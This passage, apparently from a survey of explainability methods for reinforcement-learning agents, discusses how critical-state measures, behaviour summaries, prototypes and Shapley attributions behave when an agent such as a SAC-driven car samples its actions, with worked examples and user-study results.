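The investigator can also replace the agent's action with the worst or the best one available. The table shows how the expected return changes in three of the states above.

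| State | Random action | Worst action | Best action | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry on the right, α = 5 | −1.09 | −4.76 | +1.24 | 6 |
| Start of the two-step problem | +0.15 | −0.85 | +1.15 | 2 |
| State C, α = 1 | −1.65 | −4.98 | +0.02 | 5 |

Grushin and colleagues decided against replacing the agent's action with the worst one because the investigator would have to rely on the agent's own estimate of which action is worst. If that estimate is wrong, the chosen action may be harmless. They also considered measuring the loss against an optimal policy, but finding one is often intractable. Another candidate was the variance of the return under random actions, but this can rank states in the wrong order. Suppose the policy's action is worth 100 and twenty others are worth −100. A random action then loses 190 points on average, and the variance is 1,814. If the values of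 the 21 actions are instead spread evenly from −100 to 100, a random action loses only 100 points on average, but the variance is 3,667.

The last column is the most useful for a high-entropy agent because it depends only on how the agent acts after leaving the state, not on how it chooses there. Forcing each action in turn, as described earlier, measures this range without relying on the agent's ranking of the actions. This requires a group of rollouts for every action, and picking the highest and lowest of several noisy averages exaggerates the range. If three actions each have a true success rate of 50% and get 100 rollouts, the highest and lowest measured rates differ by about 8 percentage points on average. Running fresh rollouts for the two extreme actions removes this bias.

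When the action is continuous, as in steering a car, a replacement drawn uniformly from the whole range is unlike any mistake a trained agent would make. Successive random movements also partly cancel out, so ten of them may do less harm than a small steady drift. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026), which studies robots that imitate an expert, instead looks for the most harmful disturbance within a fixed small limit. A learned critic estimates how much adding that disturbance to the expert's action raises the probability of failure. For SAC, the limit should be wider than the actor's usual spread, since the agent already makes smaller errors every time it samples.

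Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute the risk of each action from a model of the environment, without using the agent's policy. They assume that the agent takes the safest available actions afterwards. A state is critical if some but not all actions exceed a risk threshold, and dangerous if all of them do. In one of their examples, an agent is 4 metres from an obstacle. Only braking now is safe, because if the agent keeps its speed, it will collide even if it brakes at the next step.

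These labels don't change with the agent's entropy. They also reveal a weakness of true criticality, which is close to zero when a crash is unavoidable. But the method needs a model with a finite set of states and actions, and it assumes perfect control after the first action. It can therefore label a narrow lane safe even though an SAC car's random steering would soon make it hit the barrier.

### EDGE

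Testing every state separately is slow, so other researchers train a model to identify the important steps. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) predicts an episode's final reward from its states and actions, without access to the policy or its Q-values. A recurrent network first turns each step into a list of numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats similar inputs as having similar outputs, then captures how steps and whole episodes resemble each other. A linear model predicts the reward from a weighted sum of one number per step, and steps with large weights count as important.

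The standard version assigns one weight to each step number and uses the same weights for every episode. This suits games that unfold in much the same way each time. A car driven by an SAC agent may be behind a lorry at step 40 in one run and on an empty road in the next, so a single weight for step 40 means little. Guo and colleagues also describe a variant in which another network produces separate weights for each episode, which suits such an agent better.

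Their fidelity test, which later papers adopted, checks whether the chosen steps really affect the result. It takes the longest unbroken run of steps among the most important ones, replays the episode up to that point, substitutes random actions for the length of the run, and lets the agent finish. The score is

log(length of the run / length of the episode) − log(change in reward / largest possible change),

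and lower is better. If random actions in 5% of an episode change the reward by half the maximum, the score is −2.3.

This test needs a control when the agent samples its actions. Suppose the agent wins half its games from the point where the random actions begin. If we replay the game to that point and let the agent continue, the result will differ from the recorded one half the time. Since the score uses the absolute change in reward, even an irrelevant run of steps would seem to have a large effect. The control is the change that occurs when the agent resamples its own actions, and the investigator should subtract it from the score.

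Guo and colleagues also forced agents to act at random in the 30 steps that EDGE most often identified as important across 2,000 won episodes. Over 500 new games of Pong, this lowered the win rate by 65 percentage points, compared with 30 when the best alternative method chose the steps. In two games between simulated humanoid robots, EDGE's lead was only about 2 points, which is within the variation between repetitions.

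*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) predicts returns in a similar way from video alone and finds important states by masking parts of the recording.

### StateMask and its successors

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu et al., 2023) trains a second agent, called the mask, to decide at each step whether to let the original agent act or to replace its action with a random one. The mask learns to replace actions as often as it can while keeping the expected return close to the original agent's. The importance of a state is the probability that the mask lets the original agent act there. In Pong, the mask replaces actions while the ball is flying towards the opponent, but not when the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle.

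Across ten games, masking changed the average return by a mean of 5% and a maximum of 15%. StateMask had the best fidelity scores in all ten games, each tested over 500 episodes. The table shows how many percentage points the win rate fell when random actions replaced the agent's own in the 10% of steps that each method ranked most important.

| Method | Pong | You-Shall-Not-Pass | Connect 4 | DouDizhu | StarCraft II |
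|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMask | 84.9 | 35.9 | 35.4 | 29.9 | 83.0 |
| EDGE | 63.0 | 2.6 | 33.3 | 0.3 | 70.0 |
| Best minus average Q-value | 36.2 | 28.9 | 22.6 | 25.2 | 72.0 |
| State value | 0.4 | 14.8 | 26.3 | 18.6 | 77.3 |

StateMask's lead is clear in Pong but within the variation between repetitions in Connect 4 and StarCraft II. Both tests also favor StateMask because they measure the harm from random actions, which its mask learned to avoid. Results also depend heavily on the set-up. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where one robot tries to run past another, EDGE lowered the win rate by 35 points in Guo and colleagues' experiment but by only 2.6 in this comparison.

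Like true criticality, StateMask can miss important states when the agent's policy has high entropy. Where the policy is nearly uniform, replacing the agent's action with a random one has little effect on the expected return, so the state looks unimportant even if the action decides the game. StateMask requires the random action to differ from the one the agent sampled, but this only multiplies the expected loss from a single replacement by k/(k − 1), where k is the number of actions. With three actions, a loss of 1.09 becomes 1.64, and a loss of zero stays zero. Cheng and colleagues also warn that harmful and helpful replacements in the same episode can cancel out, making both states look unimportant.

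*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the training by assuming that in every state a random action is on average no better than the agent's own. Masking can then never raise the return, so the mask can be trained to maximise return plus a small bonus for each step it masks. This cut training time by 17% with similar fidelity. The assumption is equivalent to true criticality for one random action never being negative, and the soft-optimal agent in the two-step problem violates it at the start.

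A more recent successor, *MAGIC-MASK* (2025), extends the idea to teams of agents that regularly share which states are critical. It draws random actions uniformly from the legal moves, but in the driving task it excludes manoeuvres that would cause a collision. This makes testing safer, but it also hides how much the choice of action matters in states where a wrong move would cause a crash.

There is little direct evidence about SAC agents. In one RICE experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained an SAC agent on the one-legged hopper, trained a second policy to imitate it, and then improved the imitation by restarting training from states that the mask marked as critical. This worked better than the other methods they tried for continuing training. However, the mask explained the imitation, whose action distribution may be narrower or wider than the SAC agent's, and a higher score after retraining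 doesn't show that the marked states were the ones that mattered. In their main hopper experiment, which used a PPO agent, restarting from critical states gave a return of 3,664 and restarting from randomly chosen states gave 3,649, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

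## Choosing representative states and showing them to people

A car that makes ten decisions a second passes through 36,000 states in an hour, far more than anyone will inspect. Measures such as the Q-gap can rank these states, but someone still has to pick a few and show people what the agent does in them. This selection is called a behaviour summary, and it is usually a handful of short video clips. Its states are called representative because each stands for many others that viewers don't see. If we picked states at random, a summary of motorway driving would mostly show an empty road.

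### HIGHLIGHTS

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced the method that later studies often use as their baseline. It scores each state by the difference between the best and the worst action:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a).

In the state with the lorry on the right, where the Q-values are 95, 94 and 89, the score is 6. The score is the "best minus worst" range from the last section, computed from the agent's own Q-values instead of rollouts. It takes almost no computation, but any errors in the Q-values carry over to the score.

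In Amir and Amir's experiments, the algorithm ran an agent through 50 simulated games and kept a list of the five most important states so far. Whenever a new state scored higher than the lowest one on the list, it replaced that state. Each state on the list was shown in a clip of 40 steps, ten of them after the important state, so that viewers could see how the agent got there and what it did next. After adding a clip, the algorithm skipped the next 50 states to prevent overlaps.

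The five clips can still be nearly identical. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, therefore compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary, and replaces that one if the new state scores higher. Suppose a summary has room for two clips and contains the lorry (6 points) and a vehicle that brakes hard in front of the car (100 points). The car then meets another braking vehicle, which scores 90. HIGHLIGHTS would replace the lorry with it. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares it only with the first braking vehicle, which scores higher, so the summary stays the same and keeps the lorry.

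Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with three agents trained on Ms. Pacman for 200, 400 or 2,000 games. Participants watched summaries of two agents and chose one to play for them, with a bonus for picking the better player. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with randomly chosen clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. The opening clips misled people about the best agent, possibly because it took more risks early on. In the second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV raised the odds by a further factor of 4.2 when people compared the two weakest agents, which were the hardest pair to tell apart, but made no significant difference for the other pairs.

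People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In one comparison, people chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers don't realise how much a short summary leaves out.

Some later work, including *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), replaces the worst action in the formula with the second-best. The example states from earlier sections show that this change makes the formula worse for a high-entropy agent.

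| State | Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry on the right | 95, 94, 89 | 6 | 1 |
| A | 5, 1, 0 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 3, 2.5, 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 5, 5, 0 | 5 | 0 |

The second-best formula gives state C a score of zero, even though one of its actions is much worse than the others. With continuous steering, the formula fails altogether because there is always another angle almost identical to the best one.

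The original formula also has a weakness. Amir and Amir point out that when there are many actions, an agent may never consider the worst one. That is nearly true of the motorway car in the lorry state at α = 1, but at α = 5 the car takes its worst action 14% of the time. For an SAC agent with continuous steering, the minimum Q-value will often be at full lock, where the critics have had little training data. An investigator could restrict the formula to the range of actions the agent samples in practice.

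### What sampling does to a summary

Amir and Amir define a policy as a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, and *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) assumes the same. If that holds, a clip of the agent in a given state shows what it always does there, but if the agent samples its actions, the clip shows only one of the things it might do.

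Sampling also changes which states get into the summary. A high-entropy agent visits more states than a near-deterministic one, and HIGHLIGHTS keeps only the extremes. Suppose the car comes close to a collision in one journey out of 100. There is a 39% chance that 50 simulated journeys include at least one near-collision, which would probably fill one of the five clips. If none occurs, viewers won't learn that the agent has near-collisions. If two summaries of the same agent are made with different random numbers, there is therefore a 48% chance that only one will show a near-collision. Running more simulations doesn't solve the problem, because a thousand journeys would contain about ten near-collisions, enough to fill all five clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would probably keep fewer of them, but even one clip would devote a fifth of the summary to an event that occurs in 1% of journeys.

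The actions shown in the clips also depend on chance. If all five clips showed the lorry state at α = 5, there would be a 54% chance that at least one showed the car moving towards the lorry. A viewer who sees this in one clip out of five can't tell whether the policy does it often or rarely, since the 95% confidence interval for its probability runs from 0.5% to 72%.

Some evidence suggests that people read single events as typical. In a pilot study reported in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025), people watched a summary of a simulated car and then tried to pick out the same car among others. If the summary contained a collision, they tended to choose a car that collided, regardless of its speed or lane changes. The agent was a DQN, so the study concerns rare events in general, not sampled actions. Amir and Amir also noticed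 that participants justified their choices by pointing to specific events, and recommend that summaries convey how likely each state is.

Viewers may also not know what to look at. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that users sometimes failed to see which part of the behaviour a clip was meant to highlight, and warns that this can be critical when behaviour varies dramatically from one step to the next. An example is a car that wobbles constantly because of random steering. An on-screen marker at the decisive moment would help.

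### Showing more than one continuation

The most direct remedy is to save the simulator at the important state, let the agent continue from there many times, and show the resulting paths together. Viewers then see that the car sometimes passes the lorry on the left and sometimes on the right. The number of paths limits what they can conclude. If none of 20 continuations contains a collision, the true collision probability could still be as high as 14%. It is therefore better to show a few paths and state a percentage calculated from many more rollouts.

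This treatment is most useful in states where the outcome depends heavily on which action the agent samples. We can measure this dependence by the standard deviation of the plain Q-value over the agent's own actions. If we treat the lorry state's Q-values as plain ones, the standard deviation is 2.0 points at α = 5 and 0.5 at α = 1.

*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) already shows two continuations from one state, but to compare two different agents. One agent acts while the program checks in every state what the other would do. Where they differ, the second agent takes over for a few steps (ten in the highway simulator), and the program then returns to the state where they disagreed. It ranks disagreements by how much the final states of the two paths differ in value. A disagreement about whether to overtake on the left or the right therefore ranks low if both paths end in equally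 good states.

Amitai and Amir require both agents to take their highest-valued action every time. Without this rule, the method would find disagreements between an agent and a copy of itself. At α = 5, two copies of the motorway car would choose different actions in 61% of visits to the lorry state. Methods that measure the distance between actions have the same problem. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) searches for situations in which two robots act differently, and one of its measures is the distance between their action vectors. If two identical agents sample their steering with a standard deviation of 0.3, their steering differs by 0.34 on average. For agents that sample their actions, it is better to compare the action distributions.

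*Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, Cooper and Bannay) proposes showing people a best-case, a worst-case and a most probable scenario. It finds the extreme cases by training the environment to help or hinder the agent. For a high-entropy agent, the scenarios would also have to include the randomness in the agent's own actions, and the most probable one could then be misleading. Suppose the car makes ten decisions in a row, each with the action probabilities of the lorry state at α = 5. The most probable sequence is to keep the lane all ten times, but this happens only once in 1,800 runs. The average run contains about five lane changes. A run whose outcome is close to the average would give viewers a better idea of how the car behaves.

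### Showing probabilities, and the states an agent visits

Another option is to display the action distribution, as three bars for the lanes or a shaded wedge for steering. This shows the agent's whole range of actions in a state, including those it didn't take in the clip. But the distribution covers only one step, and successive steering errors partly cancel out, so the average error over ten steps is only about a third as large as a single one. A wedge for one steering command would make the car look much less steady than it is. And if the car executes its mean action in practice, there is no spread to show.

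Probabilities don't tell viewers why the agent favours an action. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition* pairs clips with a breakdown of the expected future reward by source. In its Pacman game, the sources are normal pills, power pills, edible ghosts and dying. For an SAC agent with a separate critic for entropy, like the one Zhan and colleagues trained, designers could add future entropy as another source. Viewers could then see when a car changes lane mainly so that it can still act randomly later.

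We can also describe an agent by the states it visits rather than by its actions. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki, 2020) gives examples where comparing actions is misleading. When chance in the environment largely overrides the agents' choices, two agents can have very different policies and still behave alike. In another example, two agents act the same almost everywhere, but only one goes through a doorway, so they spend their time in different places.

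Their method pools the states that all the agents visited and fits a mixture of Gaussians to them, which amounts to a set of overlapping clusters. For each agent, it then shifts the centre of every cluster towards the states that this agent visited there:

new centre = w × (agent's average state in the cluster) + (1 − w) × (common centre).

The weight w is n/(n + r), where n is the number of the agent's states in the cluster and r is a constant, so the centre of a cluster that the agent rarely visits hardly moves. The list of shifted centres describes the agent, and agents with similar lists behave similarly.

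Kanervisto and colleagues compared 100 stages of training for each of several PPO agents on five simple control tasks. With 64 clusters, the distances between agents were fairly stable even with few runs per agent, while simpler methods such as a single Gaussian needed many runs. They warn that highly random environments require more data, and the same should apply to highly random agents.

Passengers can't interpret a list of cluster centres, but the counts behind it can supply the frequencies that clips lack. For instance, a summary could include the fact that the car is within ten metres of another vehicle 2% of the time, followed by a clip of this. However, counts of visited states ignore the order of events. A car that changes lane every second has the same lane counts as one that changes lane once, halfway through the journey, because both spend half their time in each lane.

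### Ten critical states and two user studies

Huang and colleagues chose states differently. They ran each of their SAC driving agents for 10,000 time steps and kept the 1,000 states that were most critical by the Q-gap test. They then sorted these states into ten clusters and showed people what the agent did in the most critical state from each. The clustering used the outputs of the policy network's last hidden layer, so it grouped states that the network represents similarly, even if they look different on the screen.

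This layer determines the agent's action distribution but not which action is sampled, so an unlucky sample doesn't change a state's cluster, though it does affect which states the agent reaches. Each cluster contributes one state, whether it contains 300 or three, which hides how common a situation is. The most critical state in a cluster also isn't a typical one. If the critics are noisy, it may just be the state whose Q-gap they overestimate most.

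Huang and colleagues first studied how people react to different kinds of error, using the video game Pong and 72 participants. They constructed the sets of critical states by hand instead of taking them from a trained agent. There were six conditions:

- a correct set;
- a set that lacked an important state;
- a set with an unimportant state in it;
- a set with a state that was only slightly important;
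- a set in which the agent took a wrong action;
- no states at all, only the statement that the agent wins 95% of its games.

Participants then rated the agent and decided in which of six situations they would take control from it.

Sets with a wrong action clearly lowered people's ratings compared with the correct set on all three questions about trust, use and the need for help (p < 0.0001), but sets with missing or unnecessary critical states did not. People who saw these latter sets took control slightly more often in the two situations that really were critical, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.11). Even after seeing the correct set, almost half of people took control in a critical situation that the agent could handle.

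This matters for sampled policies because an unlucky draw looks exactly like a wrong action, the error that people reacted to most strongly. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its visits to critical states. If we show ten such states with one sampled action each, viewers have a 10% chance of seeing a mistake and losing trust in a good agent. If the error rate is 10%, they have a 35% chance of seeing no mistakes. Stating the error rate next to each clip would reduce both risks.

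In the main study, 60 participants each judged the two trained SAC agents mentioned earlier, which crashed about equally often although one had trained for less than a third as long. The less-trained agent failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle. A third of the participants saw the ten critical states of each agent, a third saw a one-minute rollout, and the rest saw how the agents acted in randomly chosen states. Everyone then judged how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of which were critical.

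The effect of the agent's quality on whether people took control depended on what they had seen (p = 0.005). People who had seen critical states were more inclined to take control from the worse agent than from the better one (p = 0.001), while the other two groups showed no such difference. The group that had seen critical states was also less likely than the others to take control from either agent.

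The trust ratings were less conclusive. They pointed in the same direction, but the interaction wasn't significant (p = 0.1), and neither were the follow-up comparisons. The better agent did score higher on one question, which asked whether people agreed with an agent's critical states (p = 0.01), but only the critical-states group could answer it. The study is therefore stronger evidence that critical states help people decide when to intervene than that they change how much people say they trust an agent. It also involved only one pair of agents, so part of the effect may come from how revealing these particular ten states were. And since Huang and colleagues didn't vary the agents' entropy, the results don't show whether viewers understood that the actions were random.

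### Prototypes

The representative states in a behaviour summary illustrate a policy but play no part in choosing its actions. A prototype is a representative state that also helps produce the action, so the explanation is part of the computation. *ProtoX* (2022) uses prototypes to explain agents that have already been trained. It groups states by both their appearance and their role in the task, so it can explain why an agent takes the same action in states that look different.

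A separate line of work started with the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net), which Kenny and colleagues introduced in 2023 in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*. PW-Net keeps a trained agent's network but replaces its last layer. People choose example states for each action, such as a sharp bend for turning left. The network turns the current state into a list of numbers, and PW-Net measures its distance d from each example. The similarity is

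log[ (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ],

where ε is a small constant. This is large when the two states are nearly identical, about 0.69 at a distance of 1, and close to zero far away. Weights that people set by hand then combine the similarities into a value for each action. The explanation for a left turn is that the present state resembles the examples of left turns.

With discrete actions, one could turn these values into probabilities and sample from them, but the spread of the resulting distribution might not match the original agent's. PW-Net outputs only one number per dimension for continuous actions, so wrapping an SAC actor this way would discard the spread of its action distribution.

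*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) chooses the examples automatically. It trains a small network to place states with the same kind of action close together while preserving the local shape of the data. It also learns one central point per kind of action and takes the recorded state nearest that point as the prototype. PW-Net then uses these prototypes in place of hand-picked ones.

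To sort continuous actions into kinds, Vamshi and Yang take the absolute value of each component, apply a function that squashes it without changing the order, and keep only the largest. A walking robot that pushes its knee motor hard in either direction falls into the same class, and the other motors don't count at all. (In the car-racing task, left and right are separate components, so direction survives there.)

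This step discards all information about randomness, and sampling can make the classes unreliable. Suppose an SAC car's acceleration has a mean of 0.5 and its steering a mean of 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. In 41% of visits to the same state, the sampled steering would be larger than the sampled acceleration, which would move the state from the acceleration class to the steering class. Using the mean action would keep the classes stable, but the prototypes would then describe a deterministic agent.

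The wrapped agents perform about as well as the originals:

| Average reward | PW-Net | Vamshi and Yang | Original agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 220.7 | 220.9 | 219.6 |
| BipedalWalker | 308.3 | 312.1 | 312.3 |
| HumanoidStandup | 74,980 | 75,113 | 74,931 |
| Pong | 10.7 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| Lunar Lander | 216.4 | 218.0 | 214.8 |
| Acrobot | −84.7 | −83.1 | −85.5 |

Most of these differences are small. The largest is in Pong, where Vamshi and Yang compared their own runs with PW-Net's published figures. Their wrapped agent also outscored the original agent in Pong, so it must have played differently, and its prototypes explain its own decisions better than they explain the original's. None of the original agents that Vamshi and Yang describe used SAC.

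They also tested whether prototypes help people predict failures. Two groups of 25 people judged whether a racing car would drive safely in 20 situations. One group saw the prototypes, and the other read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations. The groups gave similar answers for the ten familiar situations, where the car drove safely. In the other ten, which had new road types and obstacles, the car failed, and the group that saw prototypes was less likely to overestimate its safety. Each situation had a single correct answer, safe or unsafe, but for a car that samples its actions, the right answer would often be a probability.

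*This State Looks Like That* (ICML 2026) introduced ProtoSAC, which keeps the policy stochastic and builds prototypes into the SAC actor from the start of training instead of wrapping a trained agent. Each prototype represents a cluster of states and has its own Gaussian action distribution. The actor generates actions from a mixture of these Gaussians, weighted by how similar the current state is to each prototype. ProtoSAC matched the performance of standard SAC on eight continuous control tasks, from balancing a pendulum to landing a lunar module, but this comparison doesn't measure whether the prototypes help people understand the agent.

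A mixture like this could show people where the randomness comes from. Suppose a lorry is ahead, and the state resembles two prototypes equally. One has a mean steering command of −0.5 and the other of 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the actor picks one of the two Gaussians and samples from it, the variance of the steering is

0.1² + 0.5² = 0.26,

and 96% of it comes from the choice between the prototypes. A passenger could learn that the car has two ways round the lorry and follows each fairly precisely. A standard SAC actor, with its single Gaussian, can't represent this. The way the actor combines the prototypes is crucial, however. If it averaged the two means instead of choosing between them, it would steer straight at the lorry.

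### How people read random behaviour

Few studies have examined how people interpret an agent that acts at random. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) comes close, using a language model to write summaries of agents' behaviour. The program records 50 episodes, translates every observation and action into words, and prompts the model to describe the patterns. It generates ten summaries and selects one that is neither the most nor the least typical of them.

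Their user study, with 192 participants, included three agents that had to find a key and unlock a door in a small grid world. One had a wide view, one could see only nearby squares, and one chose every action uniformly at random. Participants received either the written summary or a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video summary of an agent, then had to identify that agent among three short videos. They did better than guessing with both kinds of summary for all three agents. The difference between text and video was not significant for any agent, including the random one (p = 0.41).

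This shows that people can recognise a completely random agent, but that is an easy case. The agent never unlocked the door in 500 episodes, so viewers only had to notice that it got nothing done. An SAC agent completes its task while varying how it does so, and viewers have to work out which parts of its behaviour serve a purpose.

Explanations may even make this harder. In another part of the study, 75.5% of participants preferred the written summary to the video. One of them commented that the agent sometimes "seems to turn random corners" and that the summary explained why. This participant had watched one of the two trained agents, which both learned with PPO and had their actions sampled, so some of those turns may have resulted only from random sampling. The participant was satisfied with the explanation either way. Admoni and colleagues had six experts check the summaries of the trained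 agents, and the experts judged about 82% of the points correct, but this check didn't include the random agent.

A better test would ask people for probabilities, such as how many times out of 100 visits to this state the car will move left. Menkes and colleagues score summaries in a way that would suit this test, although they use a program in place of a person. They train a simple model on the actions in a summary, then measure the average log probability it gives to the agent's actions in other runs. With this scoring, people can expect to do best by giving the probabilities they actually believe. In the lorry state at α = 5, a model that predicts the true 47%, 39% and 14% scores −1.00 on average. A model trained only on clips of the car keeping its lane scores −2.44 if it gives that action 98% and splits the other 2% evenly between the remaining actions.

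In a test of the measure, 160 people had to decide when to take over from a simulated car. Those who had watched a high-scoring summary did better than those who had watched a low-scoring one (p = 0.02). But the car's flaw was systematic, since it drove badly whenever it was in the leftmost lane. The experiment did not test whether such summaries would also help people anticipate random mistakes.

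## Feature attributions and readable copies of a stochastic policy

Feature attribution estimates how much each feature of the current state, such as the gap to the next car, contributed to the agent's output. A surrogate is a model that imitates the policy and is short enough to read, such as a small decision tree. Both methods require the investigator to decide which quantity to explain or imitate. For a near-deterministic policy, this is the action. A SAC actor outputs a mean and a spread for each action dimension, and the investigator could also choose the sampled action, its probability, the entropy or the expected return. Explanations of these different quantities can contradict each other for the same state.

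### Which number to attribute

Many attribution methods use Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payoff among players. Here the features are the players and the output being explained is the payoff. We reveal the features one at a time and average each one's effect on the expected output over all possible orders. These averages add up to the difference between the output in this state and its average over all states.

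Suppose the motorway car observes only whether the road bends to the right and whether the neighbouring lanes are free. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. The mean steering command is 0.4 in a bend and 0 on a straight road. The spread σ is 0.3 if the lanes are free and 0.1 if they are occupied. We ignore squashing for now. The car is in a bend with free lanes on both sides.

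When neither feature is known, the expected mean is 0.2. Learning about the bend raises it to 0.4, and learning about the lanes doesn't change it, so the bend gets all the credit. But the free lanes make the steering three times as variable.

| Output to explain | Credit to the bend | Credit to the free lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean action | +0.20 | 0 |
| Spread σ | 0 | +0.10 |
| Policy entropy (nats) | 0 | +0.55 |
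| Log-density of a sampled action of 0.7 | +3.33 | +3.67 |
| Log-density of a sampled action of 0.1 | −0.67 | +1.01 |
| Log-density, averaged over sampled actions | +1.33 | +2.34 |

The log-density of one sampled action explains the policy poorly, because the credit each feature gets depends on which action was drawn. The bend counts in favour of a command of 0.7 and against one of 0.1, although the state and the policy are the same. Averaging over many sampled actions removes this problem. The two averages add up to 3.67 nats, which is the average KL divergence between the action distribution in this state and the distributions in all the states the car might have been in. This number covers both the mean and the spread, but it doesn't show that the bend moves the steering to the right. Separate attributions of the mean and the spread are easier for a passenger to understand.

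According to Saulières, the usual set-up for SHAP, a popular family of methods for approximating Shapley values, has the state as input and the action as output. If the program samples a new action every time it evaluates the policy, the noise can be larger than the effect being measured. The difference between two commands sampled with σ = 0.3 has a standard deviation of 0.42, twice the bend's contribution to the mean. Holding the noise fixed avoids this, but then the free lanes receive an attribution of +0.10 for a noise value of 1 and −0.10 for a value of −1. These average to zero, so they don't appear in attributions for the mean action.

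Entropy and spread are interchangeable in this example only because we ignored squashing. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) splits the entropy of a squashed Gaussian into a term that depends only on the scale and a term that also depends on the mean and falls as actions concentrate near the limits. With σ fixed at 0.3, moving the pre-squashing mean from 0 to 2 lowers the entropy by about 2.6 nats. An attribution could therefore credit a sharp bend with reducing the entropy even if the bend has no effect on σ. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) makes a similar distinction for PPO agents, whose actions may lie near the limits because the spread is large or because the mean has moved there. Rewarding entropy after squashing affects both the spread and the mean. Investigators who want to know what makes an agent less precise should attribute either the pre-squashing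 σ or the spread of the executed commands, and say which they used.

### Shapley values for action probabilities

With discrete actions, the probabilities themselves are the natural output. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, define the probability of action a when the agent knows only a subset C of the features as

π_C(a|s) = sum over states s′ of p(s′ | the features in C) × π(a|s′),

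where p is the share of time that the agent spends in s′ among all the states that match the known features. Shapley values then divide the difference between the action's probability in this state and its average probability.

This works well for high-entropy policies. Suppose the only feature that varies is whether there is a lorry on the right, and there is one half the time. The Q-value of moving right is 89 with the lorry and 94 without it. At α = 5, the lorry contributes +4.6 percentage points to keeping the lane, +3.8 to moving left and −8.4 to moving right. A feature's contributions add up to zero across the actions because the probabilities add up to 1. But at α = 0.1, the car almost never moves right with or without the lorry, so the contributions are close to zero even though the lorry makes moving right much worse.

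The attribution in the same example can be misread. If the car happens to move left, the lorry gets a positive attribution for that action, although it has no effect on the Q-value of moving left. The lorry made moving left more probable only by making moving right less probable. Showing the contributions to all three probabilities makes this clear.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), Beechey, Smith and Şimşek prove that π_C is the closest possible imitation of the policy, in mean squared error, for an agent that sees only the features in C. They also show that π_C can give credit to a feature the policy ignores. In their example, a vehicle meets two road signs, "right, 10 miles" and "left, 2 miles", and turns in the direction shown each time. Direction and distance each get a credit of 0.25 for the right turn, although the vehicle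 ignores the distance, because either is enough to predict the turn. Filling in unknown features independently of the known ones would give the distance zero credit, but it would also mean querying the policy about signs that don't exist, such as "right, 2 miles".

For continuous actions, the framework assumes a Gaussian with a fixed variance and attributes only its mean. An SAC actor's variance changes from state to state. The method ignores these changes, so it would assign the free lanes in the bend example an attribution of exactly zero. A simple remedy is to apply the same calculation to σ. Beechey and colleagues give no worked example with continuous actions, because it would require estimating how often the agent visits each part of a continuous state space.

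A feature can also affect behaviour without affecting results. At the first junction in the road-sign example, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes, so the sign affects which way the agent turns but contributes nothing to the return. To measure contributions to the return, Beechey and colleagues let the agent act on partial information in one state and follow its normal policy everywhere else. In one of their grid worlds, the horizontal position contributes more than the vertical position to the probability of the best action, but both contribute equally to the return because knowing the horizontal position also makes the worst action more probable. Attributing only the action taken would often miss such effects in an agent that spreads its probability widely across actions.

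Attributing the critic's estimate to features explains the predicted return, not the agent's choice of action. In a second grid world, the best action is always to go north, so the agent earns 8 points from the lower row no matter which coordinates it can see. The vertical coordinate still gets a credit of −0.5 there because it lowers the predicted return from an average of 8.5 to 8. An SAC critic also counts future entropy bonuses, so a feature might get credit merely because it leads to states where the agent can act more randomly.

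Published attributions of an SAC actor's mean or spread appear to be rare. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which concerns actor-critic agents more broadly, computes Shapley values from the value critic. By the argument above, these values explain the critic's prediction of the return, not the choice of action.

Measuring contributions to the return takes many rollouts. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, so at the 770 rollouts per group from the earlier calculation, explaining one state would take almost 800,000. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid most of this computation by training networks. One network predicts the policy's action probabilities from a state with some features blanked out. Since it doesn't receive the missing features, it learns the average over the states that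 match the remaining ones, which is the π_C that the formula requires. Another network learns to output the Shapley values of all the features at once. For returns, a single value function covers every state and subset. The method is written for discrete actions, but the first network could also learn to predict μ and σ.

### Saliency maps

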